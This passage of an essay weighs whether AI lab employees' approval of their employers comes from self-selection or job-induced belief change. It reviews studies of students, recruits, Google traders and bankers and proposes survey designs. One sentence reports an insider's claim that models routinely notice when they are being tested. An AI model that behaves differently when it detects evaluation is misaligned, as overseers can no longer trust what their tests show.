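Goossens and Méon compared different people at different stages, so some of the effect could come from students dropping out, as in Zurich. But *Economics students* (Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2021) drew a similar distinction, describing the students as "self-selected in preferences and indoctrinated in beliefs". "Indoctrinated" is a loaded word, since mutual gains from trade are among the better-supported ideas in economics, and a student who comes to believe in them may have been convinced by good arguments. We can't tell from any of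 these designs whether a change was truth-tracking or truth-blind, because everyone in each treated group studied the same subject.

To follow the same people over time, researchers have to link each person's answers, which can discourage honesty when the questions are sensitive. Dzionek-Kozłowska and her colleagues asked 530 second-year students how likely they and others were to act honestly in six situations. Students who had taken 140 hours of economics didn't expect more dishonesty than students of other subjects. To encourage honest answers, the researchers collected nothing that could identify anyone, so they couldn't survey the same students before and after the course. Researchers who survey employees about their employer face the same trade-off, and employees have more to lose than these students did if their answers are traced to them.

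Critics of the labs worry most about the effect of money, but nobody paid these students to study economics, and none of them would have lost a large sum by deciding that economics was harmful. The null results are therefore some evidence about the effect of ideas and classmates, but almost none about the effect of money.

### Military recruits

Military service is more immersive than university. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) followed 1,261 young German men from their last year of secondary school. Germany still had conscription, but men could do civilian service instead. Those who did were a good comparison group, because they left school at about the same age as the soldiers and then also served for a period in organisations they might not otherwise have chosen.

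The researchers measured personality before anyone enlisted, and found selection. Men who later joined the military were less agreeable (roughly, less trusting and considerate), less prone to worry and less open to new experiences than those who didn't. The researchers also found change. After training, recruits were less agreeable than comparable men who had not served, and the difference was still there five years later, when most had gone on to university or jobs.

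The men who joined were already less agreeable, and joining seems to have increased the difference, so selection and change worked in the same direction on this trait. The men also differed on the other two traits at the start, but training had no comparable effect on those, so the traits that attract people to an organisation aren't always the ones it changes.

The study controlled for the men's personalities at school, as far as tests can measure them, but it could not control for their reasons for choosing the army. A man who expected and wanted to become tougher might have changed this way without any training. Still, personality is thought to be fairly stable in adults, so if months of military service can change it for years, it would be surprising if a job could never change an employee's opinion of the employer. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to lab employees,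 because the recruits lived in barracks, followed orders all day and were much younger than most lab employees.

### Google employees' bets on their own company

Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used Google's internal prediction markets to study what employees believed about the company. Staff bought and sold contracts on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use a product. Suppose a contract pays 1 unit if a product launches by June and nothing otherwise. An employee who thinks the chance is 70% should buy it at 0.60 and sell it at 0.80, so her trades show what she expects. Traders used play money, which they could exchange for chances to win prizes.

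*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2009) reports that the markets were too optimistic. Contracts on outcomes that were good for Google cost more than they turned out to be worth.

Newly hired employees took the optimistic side of the trades. If working at Google had gradually made people optimistic, the longest-serving staff should have been the most optimistic, and they weren't. The finding fits the earlier argument about noisy estimates, that people join the company they overrate and experience then corrects some of the error. It doesn't prove that argument, because the economists compared recent hires with people who had joined years before, when Google was smaller and riskier and may have attracted a different sort of person. Optimists may also have left sooner. Ruling out these explanations would require following the same employees from their first week.

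The optimism was also stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Selection can't explain this, because a company's workforce hardly changes from one day to the next. It doesn't look like learning either. If good news had raised both the share price and a project's real chance of success, the contracts would have been worth their higher price, but they became more overpriced. This is about as clear an example as field data provide of beliefs changing for reasons unrelated to the truth. It doesn't show whether the employees' own shares were responsible, because a rising share price also cheers up people who don't own any.

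Colleagues also had an influence. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades, and sitting close together predicted this similarity better than friendship or working on the same project did. Google moved its staff around so often that the economists could check whether people's trades came to resemble those of their new neighbours. They concluded that the pattern was not explained by like-minded people choosing to sit together.

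Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, added data from Ford and an unnamed basic materials producer. All three companies' markets did rather well, with average squared errors up to 25% smaller than those of the companies' own experts. The most notable bias was optimism in Google's market, which shrank over time. More experienced and more successful traders bet against it, and some of the less skilled ones stopped trading.

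Google's traders could learn that they were too optimistic because each question was settled within months and they lost their wrong bets. No such bet settles whether an AI company is net positive, so an employee who is too optimistic about that doesn't get the same correction. The markets also measured expectations of success, and an employee can be sure that her company will hit its targets while doubting that this is good for anyone else.

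### Mortgage bankers' own houses

People sometimes praise their employer's business while privately expecting it to end badly. One way to check whether an employee is sincere is to look at what she does with her own money. Financial choices that would make sense only if she believed her own praise are evidence that she does, at least when they are expensive and she doesn't expect anyone to be watching.

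Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong applied this idea to the American housing bubble in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling the bundles to investors. Many people later suspected that such managers had sold the bundles knowing the market would crash. If so, the managers should have sold their own houses, or at least put off buying, between 2004 and 2006. The study compared them with lawyers who didn't specialise in property and financial analysts who covered companies unconnected with housing, both well-paid groups that knew less about mortgages.

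On average, the securitisation managers neither sold in time nor showed any special caution. Some groups were especially aggressive in buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. So most of the managers seem to have sincerely believed in the housing market, and they were wrong about it even though understanding it was their job.

The result is evidence against the view that insiders must know better than they let on, but it doesn't show how the managers came to believe in the market. People who were optimistic about housing may have gone into mortgage finance, or working there may have made them optimistic. The study has no record of what the managers thought before they entered the industry, and comparing them with the lawyers and analysts doesn't settle the question, because those groups had chosen different careers. Large bonuses may also have encouraged some managers to buy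 bigger houses regardless of what they expected prices to do.

Buying a house reveals what someone believes about house prices. It would be harder to find a purchase that reveals whether someone thinks her employer is good for the world. A lab employee who keeps shares she could sell shows that she expects the company to prosper, but she might expect that even if she thought it dangerous.

### Shares given out at random

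Researchers can isolate the effect of owning shares by giving them to randomly chosen people. Those who receive shares and those who don't are then alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Because nobody chose which group to be in, selection can't explain a later difference in their opinions, and any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the shares.

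Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo separated selection from belief change in an experiment before Israel's 2015 election. For *Valuing Peace* (2019), they recruited about 1,300 likely voters and gave some of them small holdings of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, with incentives to trade them for up to seven weeks. They sent participants no political messages. Those given assets became around 5 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process, and less opposed to concessions for peace.

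People who owned assets became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and having something at stake seems to have made them notice facts they had previously ignored. Financial self-interest doesn't explain the effect very well, because one vote would not change the value of anyone's holding. Jha and Shayo conclude that the effect did not come from a direct material incentive to vote a certain way.

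This suggests how shares in an AI lab could influence an engineer who, like the Anthropic employee mentioned earlier, hardly ever thinks about her shares during an argument. They could affect which news she reads and which risks she notices, and so shape what she believes before the argument begins. Those beliefs may still be accurate. The Israeli participants did not learn anything false about the cost of conflict, though they may have paid less attention to other considerations.

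The experiment differs from a job in two ways that matter for lab staff. Participants had to trade, so part of the effect may come from following the markets every week instead of from ownership. Their stakes were also tiny compared with those at an AI lab. Jha and Shayo's explanation suggests that even a holding thousands of times larger may not have a much larger effect, since a small one may be enough to get someone to pay attention. A large holding could still have effects that a small one lacks, such as fear of losing the money.

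### When people changed and when they didn't

| People studied | What researchers measured | Selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students | Donations | Yes | None found |
| Washington students | Donations | Yes, for economics majors | Only among non-majors |
| Amherst students | Generosity and policy views | Yes | None found, except perhaps on immigration |
| Business and law students | Self-interest | Yes | None found |
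| Business and economics degree students | Prosocial values | Removed by the design | Yes |
| German recruits | Personality | Yes | Yes, on one trait |
| Google employees | Forecasts about the company | Likely, but not proven | Yes, with the share price |
| Mortgage bankers | House purchases | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Israeli voters | Votes | Removed by the design | Yes |

Researchers who studied people before they joined an occupation nearly always found that those who later joined already differed from everyone else. A critic who attributes all the agreement at an AI lab to money and immersion would need to explain why labs are an exception.

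The studies that found no change mostly measured generosity and self-interest, often over a single course. Forecasts, votes and beliefs about markets changed more readily. Approval of an employer seems more like these than like generosity, so relying on the Zurich result would probably lead us to underestimate belief change at AI labs. The German recruits don't fit this rough pattern, because their personalities changed, and personality should be harder to change than opinion. The studies also differ in so many ways that the kind of belief may not explain their results.

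Selective exit gets the least attention, although the Zurich figures show that it is easily mistaken for belief change. The gap there more than tripled between the basic stage and the main stage, but Frey and Meier found no detectable effect when they compared the same students over time. Readers could make the same mistake with a survey of AI lab staff that found much higher approval among people with four years' service than among new recruits.

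## The evidence on AI lab employees so far

The most direct evidence would come from asking a representative sample of lab staff whether their company is net positive, but none of the surveys described here did that. The other evidence is a question from job interviews, an inference from salaries, and statements by people who chose to speak up. It illustrates how selection and belief change could work at a lab, but gives little idea of how much agreement either has produced.

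### Surveys of staff and researchers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. In June 2026 it was still collecting answers and had promised a report. The questions cover which concerns employees know about, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where staff can take them. AIWI's description of the survey doesn't mention a question about whether the company does more good than harm.

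Employees volunteer for this survey, and those with a complaint have more reason to do so, so the share who report concerns may well be too high. Fear could also lower that share. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a nervous employee who notices this may not take part. The questions about barriers to speaking up might still give some idea of how many staff have doubts but keep quiet, and so look like believers to an outsider.

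Much larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, which was 15% of those contacted. The survey took place in October 2023. Respondents had to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These were the median answers, which need not add up to 100%:

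| Long-run effect on humanity | Researchers in academia | Researchers in industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the good outcomes and no less worried about the worst one. On separate questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was also 5% in both groups. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the belief-change explanation, in which people stop seeing the danger at all once a company pays them.

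But "industry" is a poor proxy for frontier labs. It covers every company that employs a published AI researcher, and the labs were still small in 2023. If one in twenty industry respondents worked at a frontier lab, the median would hardly have moved even if all of them had put the chance of extinction at zero. The survey also left out lab researchers who had not published in those venues, along with nearly everyone in sales, security or recruitment. And it measured whether people expect AI to go well, not whether they think well of their employer.

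Even the small difference in hopefulness may have nothing to do with employers. Median estimates for the two good outcomes were 15% and 30% among respondents with a first degree from Asia, compared with 10% and 25% among those with one from North America. If a larger share of the industry researchers had studied in Asia, that alone could produce the gap. Grace and colleagues also surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show whether optimists went into industry or became optimistic there.

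The survey is more useful as a description of the pool that labs hire from. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith are therefore not unusual among AI researchers in rating the danger that high. Their worry doesn't show that Anthropic attracts exceptionally worried people, since a lab that hired at random from these researchers would also have employed many people as worried as they are.

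In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about a risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. A version of this problem affects all of this evidence.

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and find where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. In a 2026 revision covering 493 episodes, they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that don't just follow from other disagreements. On existential risk, 40% of these were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts, both well above the shares expected from the mix of premises in the arguments. Disagreements about facts and values were rarer than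 expected. For example, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

Truong and colleagues studied podcast guests, not a sample of lab staff, and did not ask why the speakers came to hold their beliefs. They assumed only that the speakers were trying to be coherent, not that they were sincere. But their result suggests that a job could improve employees' opinion of their employer by changing their forecasts. An engineer who still cares about extinction could come to approve of her employer if she expected somewhat more gradual progress, and it may be years before anyone can show that she was wrong. Selection could also explain such approval, because the same uncertainty lets people's forecasts differ widely before they apply for a job.

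### Anthropic's culture interview

According to Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026, every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that could reduce revenue. Both memories may be accurate, since a former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script. Someone on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, wrote that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless stock, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

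This question screens for a willingness to lose money, which is different from believing that Anthropic is net positive. A candidate who thought the company was doing terrible harm could honestly give a perfect answer, because she would be glad if it abandoned AI and its shares became worthless. She would probably reveal her view elsewhere in the interview, or never apply. If the question works as intended, its main effect may be to reduce belief change, by keeping out some of the people whose opinion of the company would depend most on what their shares are worth.

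Asking candidates about the mission may not screen them very well, because they can guess the right answer. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching or mock interviews. Suppose half the candidates would put the mission first, and everyone in that half says so. If 20% of the other half also say so, 83% of the candidates who give the right answer mean it. If 80% of the other half say so, the figure falls to 56%, only slightly above the 50% among all candidates.

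An unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This is one person's second-hand account, but one would expect such doubts at a company whose shares have become so valuable. People who joined when the shares were worth little needed another reason to come. Most of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024, so selection by belief could have been strong among the early employees and still explain little of the agreement among current ones.

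It is also unclear when the company began asking the question. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in a video from about two years earlier that there had been a culture interview from the start. These accounts are consistent if the interview is old and the question is new, in which case the question can't explain why the longest-serving staff approve of the company.

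There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic tries to screen candidates, but almost none about how much difference the screening makes. Nobody has published how many candidates fail the culture interview, or whether those who fail think less of the company than those who pass.

### What salaries can show about motives

A contributor to an online forum tried to infer the motives of Anthropic's staff from their pay. People generally accept less money for work they believe in, so if most of the staff joined for Anthropic's focus on safety, the company should be able to pay them noticeably less than OpenAI pays people of similar skill. The contributor saw no significant difference in wages and concluded that safety matters relatively little to most of Anthropic's employees. The contributor also predicted that many of them would threaten to leave if executives knowingly cut the value of the company's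 shares, for instance by slowing down for safety. Most of OpenAI's staff made a similar threat in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

The contributor objected to this argument that Anthropic may be choosing from a smaller pool of people who care about safety, and that this scarcity could raise their pay by as much as their conviction lowers it. Someone else replied that companies with a strong mission don't usually have to pay extra, and gave the example of SpaceX, which hires people who put up with bad working conditions because they are passionate about its mission. The contributor accepted this and added that motivated staff might also earn more by working better, but thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if these effects cancelled exactly.

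A simpler explanation for equal wages, which doesn't depend on a coincidence, could be that the company makes the same offer to everyone at the same level. Suppose Anthropic needs 100 engineers at one level. Eighty believe in the mission and would come for $400,000, while the other 20 would go to a rival unless they were offered at least $550,000. A company that bargained with each engineer could pay the believers less. But Axios reports that Anthropic has a standard process for pay and doesn't negotiate offers. If all 100 engineers get the same offer, it has to be $550,000. An outsider comparing wages would then see no discount, although 80 of the engineers would have accepted one.

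Equal pay therefore shows at most that Anthropic can't fill all its jobs with people who would work for less. This is modest evidence against very strict selection, and the contributor gave no figures for the wage comparison it depends on. Willingness to work for less is also a poor measure of whether someone thinks well of Anthropic. A safety researcher who thinks the company does harm might accept a pay cut to work there if she thought her own research would reduce that harm, and a firm believer in the company might want the highest salary she could get so she could give it away.

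The forecast of a revolt remains untested. Anthropic has turned down a deal that would have given the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and it has limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations. Anthropic lost government contracts by refusing the deal. But as Axios notes, it isn't clear that either decision reduced overall revenue, and Anthropic's app reached first place in US app stores after the dispute with the military, so staff who supported these decisions may not have had to give up anything.

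### A belief on record before the job began

Joe Carlsmith published his essay in November 2025, after leaving his previous employer and before starting at Anthropic. Anyone can therefore compare what he thought before he joined with what he says later. Most employees can only report their earlier opinions from memory.

He judged Anthropic net positive, but had several reservations. He expected to be substantially more worried than the typical leader or employee there about AI systems pursuing their own goals, and thought he might push harder for regulation. He was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on it doing good things that would severely damage its business. He also thought Anthropic might reach a point where it should drop out of the AI race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would.

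Carlsmith also worried that the job would distort his views. He thought that people in general are quite easily influenced by those around them, and that an AI company might be something of an echo chamber. He felt lucky to have published many of his main views before he joined. But he would not commit to never moving closer to his colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

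That seems right as a policy for him, since someone who rules out agreeing with his colleagues can't learn from them. But it doesn't help an outsider much. If Carlsmith came to worry less about AI systems with goals of their own, an outsider couldn't tell whether he had seen good evidence or just spent two years among people who worry less.

His essay is strong evidence that his good opinion of Anthropic did not come from years of being paid by it. It doesn't rule out earlier influences, since he had already accepted the job when he published it, knew and admired people who worked there, and had shown the text to the communications staff of both organisations. He is also not a clear example of selection by this belief. His decision depended on the effect of his own work there, so he might have joined even if he had doubted that the company was net positive. If many safety researchers reason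 this way, the labs will have hired quite a few people who never thought their employer was net positive. He was more comfortable joining Anthropic than its competitors partly because he felt that its attitudes to safety matched his own, which is a better example of self-selection.

### The argument over equity

One reader of the essay asked Carlsmith why he was willing to take shares. His job would include making judgements about Claude's character, and the reader thought that, as a basic precaution, nobody in that role should stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe.

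Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and distinguished two forms of it. Shares can bias what an employee believes, and they can also give her a reason to act against her beliefs, because the best choice for a shareholder may not be the best for the world. Only the first form involves a change in belief. He added that refusing the shares would not remove every bias, because an employee may also keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

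He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. The sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate it, and it would also give him security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He said he gave weight to both reasons, which is evidence that money matters to at least one thoughtful employee who also cares a great deal about the risks.

The Anthropic employee mentioned earlier, who considered the shares a minor source of bias, had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity. They had also considered giving up all of it, mainly so that there would be one employee nobody could suspect of this bias. They doubted that giving it up would have changed their judgement much.

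Jay Bailey's experience suggests that the employee's claim to be largely unaffected by the money is weak evidence. The employee's admission of other biases deserves more weight, because someone defending their independence has little reason to volunteer them. But the admission is still introspection, so it doesn't show how far those biases moved the employee's opinion of Anthropic.

Another commenter recalled hearing that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something is probably worse for one's judgement than holding equity. The commenter concluded that employees should refuse equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with their colleagues' influence. People usually make this comparison to excuse holding equity, but the commenter's conclusion follows, because the bias from equity isn't harmless just because the bias from colleagues is larger.

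A commenter in the discussion also suggested a reason for an employee to keep her shares. Her colleagues may take her calls for caution more seriously if caution would cost her money. Outsiders could likewise give a shareholder's warnings more weight than her praise. But the commenter thought this worked mainly inside the company, since outsiders struggle to tell what is in a lab's interest, and many think employees talk about extinction because it is good for business.

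### Distorted judgement inside the labs

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on a forum in 2026 that safety researchers' judgement at the labs is "extremely distorted". Asked for examples, he listed several:

- Researchers have an incentive to work on things that make models more capable or that can go into a product.
- Once a method seems to work, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might fail later.
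- They come to think that it is good for their company to go faster and win. Gao thought Anthropic was especially bad in this respect.
- They trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments.
- They see their own impact as tiny changes to something big, and neglect more ambitious projects.
- They overestimate what insiders know and underestimate work done elsewhere.

As evidence, Gao said that typical lab staff often underpredict both AI progress and AI's alarming failures. An engineer with shares might prefer not to expect alarming failures, which fits the suspicion about money. But if wishful thinking about the share price were shaping her forecasts, she should expect too much progress, not too little. A reply in the discussion also pointed out that many people outside the labs have underestimated progress, so these errors may have less to do with lab jobs than with how hard it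 is for anyone to expect rapid change.

Gao still works at a lab, and his dissent counts for more because selection should have made him favourable to it. His account supports belief change better than most of the evidence here because it describes incentives that act on people after they join. But selection could also produce several items on his list. For example, people who trust experiments over abstract arguments may prefer to work where they can run the largest experiments. He was also writing about how researchers judge safety work, which affects their opinion of the company but isn't the same thing.

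One participant in the discussion quoted a warning about secret information from Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg said that officials who gain access to secrets soon stop learning from anyone without access, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. Eventually they stop listening. It takes them two or three years to discover how often the secrets are incomplete or wrong. Another participant replied that this was accurate in their own experience, and added that the vast majority of lab employees have not been at a lab that long. If the parallel holds, short service doesn't protect against belief change, because a newcomer could have been at a lab long enough to start dismissing critics without yet learning how often inside information is incomplete or wrong.

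Another reader suggested that staff may call a released model very well aligned because they have seen unreleased ones that behave much worse. Their comparison would be honest and accurate, but an outsider who took the praise at face value would still be misled.

Gao thought that the labs' critics on LessWrong had their own distortions, roughly in the opposite direction, and that the best remedy was to spend time in both places and try to correct for both. A reader objected that people can easily see themselves as the sensible centre if they don't decide beforehand what the two extremes are, and that the truth need not lie between two camps just because both are biased. Gao replied that he was not recommending the middle in general, and that he considered LessWrong much closer to sane. Another participant expected a careful neutral investigator to find more distortion inside the labs than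 outside, but admitted that this would be hard to establish and that each side could make the same accusation against the other.

### A resignation before the shares vested

Jacob Coxon is the clearest case of an employee who left despite a financial reason to stay. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. According to Mint, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

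His decision is good evidence that he was sincere, because he could have waited two months, collected some shares and then said the same things. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he was also criticising a company whose success would benefit him. But those shares may have made it easier for him to give up Anthropic's. A colleague with the same doubts and no savings might have stayed. If so, the doubters who leave would tend to be those who can best afford to.

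The reports don't make clear what he thought when he joined, so his resignation could be evidence of either selection or belief change. If he already had serious doubts, his departure is selective exit, and he passed Anthropic's culture interview despite them. If he joined as a believer, he later turned against the company, a kind of belief change that outsiders rarely hear about. To judge how much of the agreement among employees comes from doubters leaving, one would need to know how much faster they leave than believers, and a single resignation can't show that.

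Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. This argument may well be right, but outsiders have made it for years, and he saw no example of it in his four months at the company. He did report from the inside that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, and that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

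The remark about paranoia is relevant to belief change because much of the case for Anthropic rests on the claim that the world would be worse off with its rivals in the lead. If colleagues exaggerate how reckless the rivals are, newcomers will come to think better of Anthropic whether or not it deserves it. Coxon had worked at OpenAI, so he could compare the talk with what he had seen there. This is one person's impression, but only an employee can make this kind of observation.

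### Staff and executives who signed the same letter

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An engineer who signs a letter alongside her chief executive is hardly defying the company, so the letter is much weaker evidence of dissent than the same number of signatures collected against management's wishes would be.

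The 533 signatories are about a tenth of Anthropic's workforce. The rest may have disagreed, not cared, or not got around to signing. About a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, even though senior people had signed openly. Some may value their privacy, but others may have expected trouble at work or online.

Hubinger and Coxon both signed. About six weeks later, one resigned in protest and the other defended Anthropic's efforts. A journalist could not have predicted from their signatures which of them would resign and which would defend the company.

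The comments that 70 signatories left are more informative. Gao wrote that no company is willing to stop on its own and that all of them must coordinate to slow down. A signatory at Anthropic likewise thought that slowing down would work only if everyone did it. Another Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down, and a Google researcher feared that a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good. All of these people could consistently call their own company net positive, because they object to a race that no single company can end. But another signatory, at Google, worried that their own company was contributing to race dynamics that make catastrophe much more likely.

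The letter counts against the idea that working at a lab makes people stop worrying about AI. It less clearly shows that the signatories were willing to lose money. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but an international agreement might also protect the leading companies from new competitors, though one OpenAI signatory said they firmly opposed regulation that served the industry in this way. The list also doesn't show whether the signatories were already worried about AI when they joined or became worried while working there.

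Carlsmith's signature is the nearest thing to a follow-up on his essay. Eight months into the job he still publicly supported restraint, and in his comment he pointed to a longer defence of it that he had published in March 2026. There is no sign that his view on this question has changed from what he wrote before he joined. But his chief executive had signed the same letter, so supporting restraint didn't require him to disagree with the company. A stronger test would be a question on which he and the company disagreed when he joined, such as whether Anthropic should ever drop out of the race alone.

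## How to test the two explanations at AI labs

Joe Carlsmith's essay is useful evidence mainly because he published it before he started work. With similar records from several hundred people, researchers could compare what happened to those people's opinions with the predictions of selection and belief change. The table gives the predictions for each process acting alone.

| When researchers ask | Selection | Truth-blind change | Truth-tracking change |
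|---|---|---|---|
| At the offer stage | People who will join already think better of the company than other qualified people do | No difference | No difference |
| Two years later | Nobody has changed because of the job, though agreement may have risen because doubters left | Staff think better of the company whether or not it does good | Staff think better of it if it does good, and not if it does harm |
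| People who declined offers | They thought less of the company from the start, and the gap stays the same | They agreed with the joiners at first, and a gap opens later | A gap opens later, but closes if they learn what the staff have learned |
| Just before and after a payout | No change | Opinions move if pay is the cause, but not if colleagues are | No change, because a payout is no news about the company's effects |
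| After leaving | Opinions stay as they were | Opinions drift back to what they would have been | Opinions stay changed, because leavers still know the facts |

A real lab will probably show a mixture of selection and belief change. Both explanations are partly right if new hires start out more favourable to the lab than other qualified people and the gap then grows.

After two years, it is hard to tell whether employees changed their minds in response to good evidence or for reasons unrelated to the truth, because nobody knows for certain which companies do good. Researchers could partly solve this by also asking staff for predictions that outsiders can check within a year. If the employees whose opinion of the company has improved also predict better than they did when they joined, they have probably learned something. I would be more suspicious of their improved opinion if their predictions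 were no better.

Basu's *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* reports that the company's stock-market filing describes a "truth-seeking environment where the best argument wins". Researchers could test this by finding newcomers and managers who disagree about the company and asking them again a year later. If the newcomers nearly always move towards the managers' views, seniority may matter more than the filing suggests. The managers may instead know more, and the record of predictions would help to decide between these two explanations.

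### Following applicants for two years

The best design would survey everyone who applies, then survey them again after one year and after two, whether they joined, went elsewhere or joined and left. The survey should ask about the company's net effect separately from the other three claims that people confuse with it, and accept "no opinion" as an answer. Ideally, applicants would take the first survey before they know what the job pays.

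The main flaw in surveying the same employees repeatedly is that some stop responding, and those who have turned against the company may be the most likely to stop. Suppose 60% of new hires approve of the company and nobody changes their mind. Two years later, 90% of those who approve answer the survey again, but only 60% of the rest do. Approval among the people who answer is then 69%, nine points higher than before, even though nobody's opinion changed. Researchers can correct this by comparing each person's two answers, but this misses anyone who lost faith in the company and stopped responding.

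Measuring leavers' opinions takes particular care. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Leavers' public statements from those years therefore understate their criticism. A confidential survey would give a more accurate picture if the leavers trusted it.

### Why length of service misleads

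Surveying current staff once and comparing long-serving employees with new arrivals would be much cheaper, but it can make selection look like belief change. Suppose a lab hires 1,000 people, of whom 600 think the company is net positive. Over the next few years nobody changes their mind, but 50 believers and 200 doubters leave. Of the 750 who remain, 550 are believers, so agreement has risen from 60% to 73%. A researcher who compared them with a new intake, 60% of whom believe, might conclude that the job had persuaded people.

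In the spring of 2024, many safety-focused employees left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. A survey of OpenAI's long-serving staff today would miss all of them.

The people a company hires also change over time. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, from "IPO hopefuls". If the second group mostly arrived later, a comparison by length of service could get the direction of change wrong. Suppose 80% of early hires approved of the company when they joined and 70% approve now, while 60% of recent hires approve. Comparing the two groups' current approval would make it seem that working there raises approval by 10 points, although it actually lowered approval among early hires by 10 points.

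### How many people the survey needs

Suppose researchers want to tell a group in which 60% approve from one in which 70% do. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level). The standard formula gives

people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

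where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power, and 0.65 is the average of the two approval rates.

Small safety teams have too few people for this comparison, although outsiders often most want to know their opinions. With 49 people per group, a survey could reliably detect only a difference as large as 60% against 85%. If all 30 members of a team answered, researchers would know exactly what the team thought, but a 10-point difference from another team would amount to only three people.

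Surveying the same people twice requires fewer participants than surveying different people each time. If 12% of new hires come to approve of the company and 2% stop approving, about 108 people answering both surveys would be enough to detect the change. This would show that opinions had improved, but researchers would still need a comparison group to show that they had improved more than they would have elsewhere.

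A fast-growing lab could hire enough people for the test. Anthropic added more than 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports more than 600 open roles. At that rate, even if only three in ten new hires answered every survey round, about six months of hiring would provide a group of 356.

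### People who declined the offer

Researchers could compare opinions of a lab among people who accepted its job offer and people who turned one down. Both groups passed the same interviews, so the lab's screening can't explain a difference between them. A gap at the offer stage measures self-selection, and if the gap widens afterwards, working at the lab may be the cause.

The weakness of this design is that people's reasons for declining can also affect what they think of the lab later. Someone who turned down a lab because she was losing faith in it might have kept losing faith wherever she worked. People also like to think they chose well, which could make the two groups' opinions diverge even if neither learned anything. The best comparison is with people who declined for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as a partner's job in another city.

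Researchers would also have to record where people who turned down a lab's offer went to work. An engineer who turned down Anthropic for OpenAI has colleagues who may think poorly of Anthropic, so a gap between her opinion of Anthropic and that of its staff would reflect the influence of both labs.

There may not be many people who declined an offer. If nine in ten candidates accept, a lab has to make 3,560 offers before 356 people have declined. Researchers need only about 220 people who declined if they survey four times as many who accepted, but even that would take a large lab or several labs together.

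### Applicants on either side of the hiring bar

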